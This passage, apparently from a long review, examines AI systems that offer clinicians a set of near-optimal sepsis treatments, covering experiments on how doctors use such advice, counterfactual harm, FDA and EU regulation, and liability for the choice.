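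The researchers tested values of ε across the whole range, with 400 games at each. Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best value, their reward was 29.65 per cent higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31 per cent higher than the agent's.

The reward was negative because it counted the tiles that caught fire, so "30 per cent better" means roughly 30 per cent fewer tiles lost. If an unaided player lost 40 tiles, a player with the system would lose about 28 and the agent alone about 29. Letting the agent play alone would therefore have achieved nearly all of the improvement over unaided players. The difference between the agent and the supported players was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but Straitouri and colleagues chose the best settings using the same games in which they measured the difference, which tends to exaggerate it.

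The players saw the same map as the agent and had no extra information, so they must have beaten it by correcting some of its mistakes among the tiles it ranked highly. The game therefore did not test whether a doctor's bedside knowledge would make the choice more valuable.

### Tuning the size of the set

Straitouri and colleagues also designed a way to find the best ε without trying every setting equally often. They treat it as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player must discover which of several machines pays best. Here each value of ε is a machine, and one complete game is one pull of the lever. The search works as follows:

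1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Play several games at the midpoint of each interval. With the settings used in the study, this means 4 games per interval in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third.
3. Discard any interval whose average result falls too far below the best. The permitted shortfall halves in each round.
4. Split the remaining intervals in half and repeat until the budget of games runs out.

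The search relies on neighbouring settings giving similar results. The random boost used to construct the sets ensures this. Without the boost, a tiny increase in ε could admit another tile in many states at once.

Straitouri and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the search, but it guarantees nothing at the settings they used, because the allowed probability of failure is above 1. Their test on results from the recorded games is better evidence. In that test, the search came closer to the best reward than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 settings.

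Since the range includes both extremes, a well-tuned system should on average do about as well as the better of the person and the agent, or improve on both. In a hospital, however, each test of a value of ε would take a patient's entire course of treatment. The first round would treat patients at ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.75, which could admit some very poor options. One run of the search in the study had a budget of 30,000 games. Straitouri and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would require extending the method to account for safety and fairness.

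### When the right choice is outside the set

An enforced set removes poor choices without requiring the person to judge when to trust the system. When the system is wrong, however, the set can also exclude the right choice that the person would have made alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) measured this effect in classification tasks, such as diagnosis, where each case has one correct answer.

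They define counterfactual harm as a case in which a person answers correctly alone but would have answered wrongly with the system. Nobody can observe both answers under the same conditions, so they need an assumption. The assumption, called counterfactual monotonicity, is that removing wrong answers from a list never turns a person's success into a failure. Harm can then occur only when the correct answer is missing from the set:

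harm = share of cases in which the person is right alone and the correct answer is outside the set.

Researchers can calculate this before anyone uses the system, from answers that people gave without it. For example, doctors could diagnose 1,000 patients unaided, and researchers could then check which diagnoses the system would have offered.

| | Correct diagnosis in the set | Correct diagnosis outside the set |
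|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 670 | 30 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 230 | 70 |

The harm is 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. If the shorter lists helped the doctors get 120 of the 230 right, overall accuracy would rise from 70 to 79 per cent, even though 30 patients would receive a wrong diagnosis that they would otherwise have avoided.

No experiment can verify the monotonicity assumption, because that would require knowing both what a person did and what the same person would have done otherwise. Experiments can check a weaker assumption, that removing wrong answers never lowers the average success rate for a given kind of case. Some doctors might then do worse with a shorter list while more do better. Under this assumption, the harm in the example could be between 3 and 26 per cent. The upper limit adds the 230 patients whom doctors misdiagnosed on their own even though the set contained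 the correct answer. A range that wide would be of little use to a hospital deciding whether to enforce the sets.

Straitouri and colleagues use a method related to conformal prediction to find set sizes that keep the average harm below a chosen limit. They tested it on people's answers from two studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A larger set is less likely to omit the correct answer but leaves the person with more wrong answers to choose from. The setting that gives the highest accuracy may therefore cause more harm than a hospital would accept.

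Researchers could not fill in the table for treatment, because the records do not show which treatment was best. They could calculate the harm only by trusting the same value estimates used to build the set.

Clinicians have had some success with lists of possible diagnoses. In a study by Jain and colleagues, cited by Straitouri and colleagues, doctors and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases when they used a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions. But doctors can often check a diagnosis with a further test, whereas no test can show afterwards whether a different dose would have been better for a patient with sepsis.

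### How intensive-care clinicians used sepsis advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* mentions only a few earlier studies of how clinicians respond to AI advice on treatment. In one, Jacobs and colleagues used a mock system to study how clinicians select antidepressants. For the paper's own study, researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records from the same Boston hospital and watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use it.

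Each clinician decided on fluids and vasopressors for four real patients while thinking aloud. They made the first decision unaided and the second with a written recommendation from the system. The third added a chart of the measurements that had most influenced the system. The fourth added a chart of five treatments ranked by the system's score and coloured by how often clinicians had given each one to similar patients. The researchers chose cases in which the system disagreed with what most clinicians in the records had done.

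The clinicians fell into four groups:

| Pattern | Number of clinicians | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted part of the advice, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor, or postponed part of it |
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan in every case |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely when unsure and rejected it when confident |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

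These patterns did not appear to depend on seniority. The "negotiate" group rated the advice more useful than the others did, and some of its members already behaved as if they had a set of options. One agreed in principle with a small dose of vasopressor but preferred to give fluid first and see whether the patient responded within a couple of hours. A set of dose combinations for the next four hours cannot represent that plan. Eleven of the 24 also said they would examine the patient next, for instance with ultrasound or by raising the legs to see whether more fluid would help. The system did not offer further examination as an option.

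Seeing five treatments did not noticeably change how often clinicians followed the main recommendation. They chose the same broad action as the system in about 42 per cent of decisions under every form of advice, and in 33 per cent without advice. With 24 decisions in each condition, the difference between having advice and having none is about two decisions.

Clinicians found cases harder with the five-treatment chart than without any advice, by 1.08 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers think the extra evidence made the clinicians consider more factors. But the chart always came last and appeared beside a written recommendation, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing alternatives from the effects of practice, fatigue or the recommendation.

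### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

An offered set will sometimes contain a dangerous treatment, and only the clinician is then left to catch it. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested how well physicians catch dangerous advice when they get a single recommendation. They placed 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a research team member playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses, read the advice and prescribed again.

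The researchers wrote the advice themselves, though it looked like the output of a reinforcement learning system. Each physician received safe advice in four cases and unsafe advice, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose, in two. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with 93 per cent of the safety ratings.

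Physicians said they would stop the system from automatically giving the doses in 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Including cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the first figure to 92 per cent, which leaves about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations neither stopped nor referred. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70 against 28 per cent), but the two groups stopped or referred similar proportions of the unsafe recommendations.

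Festor and colleagues warn that extreme doses may make physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice than they would be in practice. A dose that is moderately wrong for one patient is harder to notice, and confounded records are more likely to produce such errors. The physicians had also committed to a plan before they saw the advice, a protection that doctors would not have if a hospital system displayed its list as soon as they opened the patient's record.

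Physicians rarely changed their decisions. In half of the unsafe cases, the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, and succeeded 5 per cent of the time.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. They looked at unsafe recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations beside them or return more often to the monitor or the chart. They seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from what they already knew. Explaining each item on a list may therefore do little to help doctors find the bad one.

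The physicians would also have stopped about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations, perhaps in some cases because their own plan was different but equally reasonable. A set containing both plans might avoid this kind of disagreement, but Festor and colleagues did not test such a set.

### One recommendation compared with a list

Sivaraman and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a single recommendation and a list, in an experiment with 228 critical care physicians. They had expected a list to encourage independent thinking. Earlier studies, including a randomised trial of multiple suggestions in primary care by Altinger and colleagues, had suggested that less prescriptive advice could reduce over-reliance.

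The advice came from a model that finds the 100 most similar patient records and groups them by treatment. The 12 possible treatments combine four ways of managing fluid with three levels of vasopressor use. For each treatment, the model calculates the share of patients who died in hospital. One group of physicians saw the treatment with the lowest death rate, another saw the two or three with the lowest rates as options to consider, and a third saw the one to three with the highest rates as options to avoid. Each physician received no advice in one randomly chosen case.

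All the physicians worked through four to six complex cases online and chose from 14 to 16 plans. Five sepsis specialists had rated every plan beforehand, without seeing the advice. A plan counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient, and each patient had between one and four optimal plans.

| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
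|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. The single recommendation also did better than the options to consider, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The experiment therefore gives reason to doubt that a list is better than one recommendation, but it does not show that a list is worse.

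Physicians chose the system's recommended treatment 8.0 per cent of the time when they hadn't seen the recommendation and 26.8 per cent of the time when they had. Many others chose a treatment one step away, such as the recommended fluid with a different level of vasopressor. They did this more often when the recommendation was poor, in which case a neighbouring treatment was much more likely to be optimal than one further away.

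Physicians who saw a list chose one of the listed treatments 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent without advice. The increase was about the same whether the list was good or poor. These physicians also chose neighbouring plans somewhat less often than before. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that they tended to default to the listed options, while a single recommendation led physicians to reconsider their own plan and adapt the advice.

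That explanation is plausible, but it rests on six cases. If the best plan in the poorly advised cases happened to be one step from the recommended one, moving partway towards the advice would have worked largely regardless of how the physicians reasoned. In other cases, the same habit could lead to a worse plan.

The list in this experiment also differs from the sets that Tang and colleagues learned. It contained the two or three treatments with the lowest recorded mortality, without any requirement that they be nearly equal or any calculation of later losses. The main measure gave no credit for a treatment almost as good as the best, which puts near-optimal sets at a disadvantage. However, an analysis that used the specialists' full seven-point ratings led to the same conclusions.

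Physicians chose a treatment that was not on the list in more than 60 per cent of decisions. The cases were difficult and the advice was weak, so doctors might follow a better system more often. But the sepsis evaluation by Tang and colleagues assumed almost complete compliance, so it provides little evidence about an advisory set that doctors often depart from.

A list would also offer the most varied choices in complex cases. When Sivaraman and colleagues checked the model on 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, by 2.97 points of estimated value. For patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, the recommendations appeared 1.43 points worse, though this figure was compatible with no difference. The estimates come from importance weighting and share its weaknesses, but the difference between the two groups was significant.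 Doctors may therefore see the most varied choices when the model's ranking of them is least reliable.

### Good treatments that physicians avoided

A list of treatments to avoid is the reverse of an offered set, because every treatment not on the list remains acceptable. Physicians were free to disregard the list, but when it wrongly included good treatments, they chose the listed treatments only 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent among physicians without advice.

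Advice can thus cause something close to counterfactual harm even when doctors can still choose any treatment. A hospital that makes its set advisory cannot assume that doctors will ignore the set when it omits a good treatment. The effect may be weaker for an ordinary offered set, which leaves treatments out without labelling them dangerous, but the experiment did not measure that case separately.

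Many physicians disliked this kind of advice, and 23 said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

### Whether a list prompts thought

Automation bias would defeat the purpose of offering a set if it led doctors to take the first item. In the sepsis experiment, physicians moved towards the system's advice by similar amounts whether it was good or poor, which is consistent with automation bias. This happened both when the system gave a single recommendation and when it listed two or three options.

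Their comments also give little support to the idea that a list makes doctors think harder. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. Six complained of being confused when the system suggested very different treatments, and five of those had seen the options to consider. One wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The comments were voluntary and the numbers are small, so they can only suggest explanations.

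The complaint is understandable, since a doctor who cannot tell why two treatments are on the same list has to spend time on the system instead of the patient. The physicians in the online study took a median of 106 seconds per case, and they would have less attention to spare on a busy ward.

When treatments are listed with scores, clinicians may treat the highest-scoring one as a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, one clinician took the highest score on a ranked chart to mean that patients had done better, and said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." The score was estimated from confounded records, and a confidence interval would not have revealed the confounding.

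Showing what other clinicians did can also influence the choice. One clinician had planned to restart vasopressors but gave fluid instead after seeing that very few clinicians had restarted them. Four others found the information reassuring, and three worried that it would lead inexperienced doctors to repeat common mistakes. If the set already favours common treatments, showing how often they are used would push doctors further towards them.

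The effect of order is difficult to measure when the highest-valued treatment always comes first. If doctors choose it 60 per cent of the time, they may agree with the estimate, or they may take whatever is at the top. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by randomly ordering near-equal treatments. With three options and no effect of position, doctors would choose the top one a third of the time on average, even if they preferred a particular treatment.

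The best set size for clinicians is also unknown. In the wildfire game, fairly small sets worked best because the agent played much better than unaided people. If clinicians know more than the system about a patient, larger sets might work better, though they would take longer to read and include more poor options.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting doctors open further options if they want them. Doctors would have less to read, but a doctor who never opened the other options would be using an ordinary single-action policy. If the treatments are nearly equal, the designers would then have made the choice they meant to leave to that doctor.

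Alternatively, doctors could enter their own plan first, as in the simulated ward, and the software would show the set only if the plan fell outside it. The set would then act as a check on the doctor's plan, and most doctors would have nothing extra to read. However, doctors whose plan was in the set would never learn of an alternative that the patient might prefer.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) objects that theories of AI-assisted decisions concentrate on how far people should rely on advice, although even highly accurate systems can fail to improve decisions. How often doctors pick a listed treatment is therefore a poor measure of whether offering a set succeeds, because a doctor may follow a bad list closely or reach a better plan by questioning it.

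### Trials in working hospitals

None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. According to *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), a study protocol for a system that advises on mechanical ventilation, few AI decision-support systems are evaluated in practice. Frost and colleagues' review likewise found few prospective trials. The protocol describes a circular problem in which hospitals may want some sign of benefit before they test a system, but such evidence is usually unavailable early in research.

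The AI Clinician has reached observational testing in hospitals. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for a study in four intensive-care units in two NHS trusts. The stated aim is to confirm that the software is robust and technically reliable in daily use. This step is necessary because a system that fails to read a patient's latest blood pressure could not advise anyone safely. But a passive study cannot show whether doctors choose better treatments or patients live longer, and this one does not compare offering a set of treatments with offering a single recommendation.

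A trial that did so would face a problem that *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* identifies for all treatment advice. Clinicians said they would trust a system once rigorous evidence showed that it worked, but a trial can reveal a benefit only if clinicians use the advice. A doctor might also follow the advice only in part, by giving the listed fluid now and the listed vasopressor two hours later, or by choosing a dose halfway between two options. Researchers would have to decide before the trial whether that counts as choosing from the set, because the worst-case guarantee covers only the treatments in the set.

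## Regulation, oversight duties and responsibility for the choice

A hospital that wants to use a set-valued policy, in a trial or in daily care, needs to know whether the law treats the software as a medical device. In the United States, this used to depend partly on whether the software showed one treatment or several. Under European law, the number of options matters little compared with whether users can oversee the software.

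### The US exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The current guidance on the exemption, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria from the statute. Software must meet all of them:

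1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

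Software that fails even one criterion remains a device. Its developer can sell it, but may first need the FDA's clearance or approval. Software that meets all four criteria is still not exempt if it fits the statutory description of the highest-risk class of devices. The health secretary can also withdraw the exemption, after notice and comment, from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

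### From a list of options to a single answer

The preference for lists came from the FDA (2022), not the statute, which does not mention them. The agency held that software fails the third criterion if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A list of options passed, even if the software ranked them. The FDA cited automation bias, arguing that someone who sees a single output is more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information.

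FDA officials took questions about this reading at a webinar in October 2022. They said there was no minimum number of options and that a list could contain a couple or be lengthy, according to the transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). One caller asked whether a recommendation to do nothing could count as an option. An official replied that, on its own, it sounded like a single output, but did not say whether it would count alongside one active treatment. The sepsis policy of Tang and colleagues sometimes listed no treatment and very high doses of both drugs as options in the same set. This pairing probably reflects confounded records, but a rule about the number of options would not catch it.

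Lawyers for developers objected to the FDA's reading of the statute. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argues that it added conditions not in the statute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. Another law firm, Frier Levitt, reports the more practical criticism that developers had to build "artificial choice" into their tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option.

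Widening a set-valued policy's margin just to give clinicians a choice could harm patients. Suppose the best treatment in some state has a value of 62 on the ±100 scale, or 81 per cent survival, and the next best has a value of 50, or 75 per cent. With a margin of 5 per cent, the policy offers only the first. The developer would have to widen the margin to more than 19 per cent to include the second. If clinicians then chose the second treatment, six more patients in every hundred would die. The wider margin would also let weaker treatments onto the lists in other states.

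The FDA's argument about automation bias supports giving clinicians an alternative to compare with the recommended treatment, but the software does not have to recommend that alternative too. It could show the treatment worth 50 as rejected, with the estimated loss beside it. The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues also leaves it unclear whether a list protects against automation bias any better than a single recommendation.

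The FDA changed its position on 6 January 2026. It now intends not to enforce the device requirements ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The same software remains subject to oversight if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

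Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that a single output still fails the third criterion, and that the FDA has only chosen not to act, a choice it can reverse. They add that the FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment, and wonder whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

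This gap matters for set-valued policies because they often offer only one action. With a 5 per cent margin, the sepsis policy offered a single action in half of its states. The alternatives may have been clearly worse, doctors may rarely have tried them, or the patient may have been so ill that the relative margin permitted almost no loss. Only the first reason resembles a finding that one option is clinically appropriate.

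The closest example in the FDA's guidance is software for differential diagnosis that sometimes lists several conditions and sometimes only one, when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA would exercise enforcement discretion for such software. A developer seeking the same discretion for a sepsis tool would have to show, for every case in which the tool recommends only one dose, that the other doses were medically inappropriate rather than just missing from the records.

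### Lists that are still devices

Several of the FDA's own examples involve lists, and most of the lists in this selection are devices.

| What the software lists | What it uses | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options for intravenous fluids | Daily blood chemistry | Not a device if it meets the fourth criterion | Separate test results count as medical information |
| Ranked cancer drugs | Diagnosis, demographics and clinical studies | Not a device | The doctor can read the studies and see which best match the patient |
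| Ranked depression treatments | Diagnosis, demographics and clinical studies | Device | The doctor cannot see the full studies or which ones match |
| Follow-up options after a mammogram | Patient record, with an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases | Device | The developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the data or the key variables |
| Drugs matched to genetic variants | A gene-sequencing file | Device | The software analyses a pattern |
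| Ranked possible diagnoses | A medical image | Device | The software analyses an image |

The software in the fluid example reads one blood panel a day and suggests fluids to keep a patient hydrated and prevent acidosis. The example looks encouraging for a sepsis tool, but a policy that advises on fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours raises harder questions under each criterion.

#### Inputs

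The first criterion excludes software that analyses a pattern, which the FDA defines as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings that warn of deterioration count as a pattern, as do repeated troponin tests over 24 hours, which doctors use to assess heart damage. Daily readings of heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure apparently do not, because the FDA gives other grounds for rejecting a tool that uses them.

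The four-hour steps of the AI Clinician and its successors fall between the hourly and the daily examples. An official at the FDA webinar said there was no fixed cut-off and suggested considering what one clinician might tell another in a hallway. "This patient's blood pressure is increasing" would be normal, but an analysis of hundreds of readings would not. An intensive-care monitor produces readings continuously, so a tool that uses them would probably fail this test.

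This creates a conflict between good medicine and an easy route to market. Adding trends to the model's state describes the patient more accurately, but it also makes the software look more like pattern analysis.

#### Medical information

Blood pressure and lactate results clearly count as medical information under the second criterion, but the FDA also expects other information behind a recommendation to be independently validated, reliable and free of material omissions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of FDA slides from March 2026, gives the example of a tool that fails the criterion because it bases a diagnosis on information nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. A reviewer could raise the same objection to values learned from old hospital records, which leave out much of what the doctors knew when they chose a treatment.

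#### Recommendations

A list of doses for a doctor to consider meets the third criterion as long as the developer does not intend it to replace or direct the doctor's judgement. An enforced list is hard to reconcile with that condition, because an ordering system that blocks every other dose directs the doctor even when the list has ten items.

#### Time and independent review

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet, partly because of time. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis of advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision. It also argues that urgency worsens automation bias, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper. In 2022 the agency had counted time pressure under the third criterion too. It removed most of that language on 6 January 2026 and reissued the guidance on 29 January to correct a reference it had missed. The change makes no difference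 to a sepsis developer, because software that fails the fourth criterion still counts as a device.

The FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device partly because it supports time-critical decisions. Dosing advice differs from an alarm, and officials said in 2022 that even software for emergency departments could qualify for the exemption from device regulation. But dosing decisions can be urgent even if the model updates only every four hours, because a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need a vasopressor within minutes. A developer would have a better case for exempting a tool that helps plan the next day's fluids for a stable patient.

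A doctor with enough time might be able to check the learned values. The FDA does not rule out complex models, and an official said at the webinar that deep neural networks could meet the criteria. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and facts about the individual patient, including any missing inputs. A developer could explain that the values came from a Boston hospital's records from 2001 to 2012, that survival was the only reward, and that nine similar patients had received the second treatment on the list.

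With those facts, a doctor could decide that nine patients were too few. Checking the value of 61 beside the treatment would be much harder, because it predicts the combined effect of this dose and any later ones, and no guideline or published trial contains a figure to compare it with. If the doctor looked up how many of the nine survived, that figure would have the same confounding as the estimate. The doctor could therefore understand how the developer got the number but not judge whether it is right. None of the FDA's examples is a policy learned by reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain whether the agency would accept this as independent review.

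A set-valued sepsis tool that uses intensive-care monitoring would therefore most likely be a device, however many treatments it offered. The same method might qualify for the exemption in another disease, such as depression. Milani Fard and Pineau's sets of depression treatments came from one large trial, and clinicians rarely have to choose the next antidepressant within minutes. If the software showed the trial report and the results for similar patients, it would avoid the two faults that the FDA found in its own depression example.

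### Oversight under European law

In the European Union, a developer gains little regulatory advantage by offering several treatments instead of one. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as decisions about vasopressors in septic shock can. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any such product in class IIa or above before it is sold.

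The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 builds on this system. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. The developer can combine the paperwork for the two laws, and the same notified body can check compliance with both.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

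- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The developer must build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that installed the software and left each doctor to work out what the list meant would not meet this duty.

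These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, the date is 2 December 2027. Medical-device law applies in the meantime, so a developer who launches a sepsis tool in 2027 needs a notified body's certificate but does not yet have to comply with Article 14. The rules could change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly.

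### What a set adds to oversight

A list shows the doctor that the system has not found one treatment far better than the rest, which is useful information that a single recommendation hides. But it does not show why each treatment was included or why others were left out. To interpret the output correctly, as Article 14 requires, the doctor needs to know at least the rule used to build the list, how many extra deaths per hundred patients the margin permits, and the number of patients each estimate is based on.

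A doctor who chooses the third treatment instead of the first is still using the output, not overriding it. To disregard the output, the doctor must be able to order a treatment that is not on the list, which an enforced set prevents unless it has an exception for emergencies. Even a doctor who has the right to override might not use it if that means phoning an administrator at three in the morning to unlock a dose.

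Milani Fard and Pineau's guarantee applies separately in every state, so a doctor can override the list for one decision and return to it at the next. The later lists still keep the worst case close to the best achievable from the patient's new state. The guarantee does not cover the decision made outside the list.

To override the list, a doctor must also realise that the right treatment is missing, and the list doesn't help with that. The software could let doctors open the excluded treatments and see why each was left out. It could also mark treatments excluded for lack of evidence differently from those with poor estimated results. A doctor who saw "fewer than five similar patients" beside the planned dose would then know that it was excluded for lack of evidence, not because its estimated results were poor.

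### Who answers for what

It is reasonable to hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled, and the clinician chooses the treatment from the list. If a doctor hears fluid in a patient's lungs and still gives 1 to 2 litres of fluid because that dose is on the list, the mistake is mainly the doctor's, since the list described an average patient and the doctor had information about this particular one.

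Unless the hospital changes them, the developer sets the reward, the possible actions, the minimum number of records and the margin. These settings determine which treatments the clinician sees and which are left out. Suppose confounded records lead the policy to leave out the high doses that a severely ill patient needs. If the doctor picks the best of the remaining options and the patient dies, the fault lies in the list, not in the doctor's choice.

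The hospital decides whether to install the system, which patients to use it for, and whether doctors can order treatments outside the set. It is responsible if it treats children using a policy learned from adults, or if it requires doctors to follow a set that the developer supplied as advice. It also has to train the staff and act on reports of bad sets. If it sets the margin itself, it takes over responsibility for the loss the margin permits.

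These responsibilities can overlap. A dangerous dose may reach a patient because the developer listed it, the hospital never tested the software locally, and the doctor failed to notice the danger. The doctor's carelessness does not excuse the developer or the hospital.

### Does a choice shift the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

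An offered set could put a doctor in that position. After a death, the record would show that the doctor freely chose and ordered one of three treatments. Yet the doctor may have had very little influence on the outcome, and less than the developer who decided which treatments to list. In the invented sepsis list at the beginning, the doctor's choice changes the patient's chance of survival by at most 1.2 percentage points. If the developer excluded a treatment that would have given this patient a 90 per cent chance, compared with 81 per cent for the best one listed, the exclusion lowered the patient's chance by at least 9 points.

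Doctors are already responsible for the treatments they order, and a single recommendation would not change that. A set of near-optimal treatments gives them more options and more room to use their professional judgement about the individual patient.

This reply is convincing when the doctor has time to think, can see how the treatments differ and is free to choose something else. It is much less convincing when the doctor has to choose from the set in an emergency. The listed treatments may all share a flaw, such as too much fluid, in which case being free to choose among them doesn't protect anyone. Doctors should bear less of the blame the more their choices are restricted.

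### What mock jurors think

Jurors may divide responsibility less carefully. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how people judge doctors who use AI advice. They gave 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended a standard or non-standard drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

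When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended a non-standard dose, participants did not judge doctors who rejected it and gave standard care less harshly than those who accepted it. Participants therefore did not see following the system as reckless, even when its advice was unusual.

The experiment used single recommendations, so applying its findings to sets takes some guesswork. If a list contains one standard treatment and two unusual ones, a doctor who picks the standard treatment can claim to have followed both ordinary practice and the system. That may be the safest choice in court, whether or not it is best for the patient. Doctors who reasoned this way would rarely use the other options, and the set would do little more than reinforce current practice.

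A second risk is that jurors may hold the software's output against the doctor. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI system had detected the abnormality than if the system had missed it too.

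Software that offers a set of treatments always displays some that the doctor did not choose. If a patient dies after receiving one of three listed treatments, a lawyer can ask why the doctor did not choose either of the other two. A longer list gives the lawyer more alternatives to raise, although no one knows how the patient would have fared on them. Two online experiments with hypothetical cases cannot predict a verdict, since real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. But the experiments do give doctors a reason to want a record of their reasons for choosing a treatment.

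### Claims against the developer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by pointing to the doctor's choice. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

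If a defect in the system and a doctor's mistake together cause an injury, the mistake does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The developer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the doctor or hospital under national law. Showing that a person made the final choice is therefore not enough for a defence. It could still help the developer to argue that the list of treatments was sound and that the doctor's choice alone caused the harm.

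It is difficult to say what counts as a defect in a set of treatments. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The margin is designed to let in treatments slightly worse than the best, so a patient who received one could argue that the software worked as designed and was still not safe enough. A court would probably want to know how much worse a treatment was allowed to be, what patients gained in return and whether the developer had told the hospital about it. A treatment missing from the list raises the same issue, and the developer would have to explain the rule that removed it.

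Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for the modified product. A hospital might take on this liability if it doubled the margin or changed the software to block all other treatments. National law still governs claims that a doctor was negligent.

Under the Directive, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant records once a patient has presented a plausible claim. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

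### What an audit would need

After a death, an investigator would have to reconstruct the decision as it stood at the time. Ordinary hospital records contain the dose the patient received but not the list behind it. An audit would need these records:

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The inputs the software read, with times and missing values | Whether the list was based on the patient's actual condition |
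| Model version, reward and margin | Whether the list can be reproduced, and how much loss the designers had permitted |
| The full offered set, with its order and any figures displayed | What the clinician saw |
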